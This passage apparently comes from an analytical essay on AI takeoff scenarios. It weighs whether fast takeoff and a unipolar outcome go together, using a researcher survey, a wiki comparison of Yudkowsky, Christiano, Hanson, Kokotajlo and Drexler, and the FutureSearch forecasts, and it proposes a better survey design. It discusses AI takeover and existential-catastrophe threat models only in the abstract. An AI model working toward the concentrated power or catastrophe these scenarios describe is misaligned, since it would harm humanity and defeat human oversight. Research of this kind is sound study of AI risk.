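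The closest evidence comes from a survey of leading AI safety and governance researchers. They estimated that brain in a box and the two parts of *What failure looks like* together cover about half of existential catastrophes from AI. All three scenarios fit the pairing. But a researcher can consider them likely without believing that speed and polarity depend on each other, and the combined figure does not show how likely the researchers considered the mixed scenarios.

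The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares five thinkers on whether they expect a discontinuity and whether they expect a single winner. The five are Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson, Kokotajlo and the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects many specialised AI services. Four of them expect either both or neither. The exception is Kokotajlo, who thinks one project could win without a discontinuity.

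This agreement is weaker than it looks. The page defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, which already includes concentrated power. The entries are also an editor's reading of what each person wrote, and some have question marks.

Two recent projects consulted experts but did not ask them to estimate both takeoff speed and polarity. The Centre for Future Generations discussed its scenarios with 20 specialists and decided not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared their forecast with one from four forecasters at the company FutureSearch, but only on speed. The FutureSearch group expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher to take 0.55 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 0.3.

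In a better survey, each expert would estimate the chance of a unipolar outcome if takeoff is fast and if it is slow, then give both estimates again assuming no new paradigm arrives. Suppose an expert's first estimates are 60 and 20 per cent. If the second pair were nearly equal, paradigm change would explain most of the link that expert sees between fast takeoff and a unipolar outcome. If the estimates stayed at 60 and 20, something else would have to explain the link, and the survey could repeat the test with the bottleneck or any other rival held fixed.
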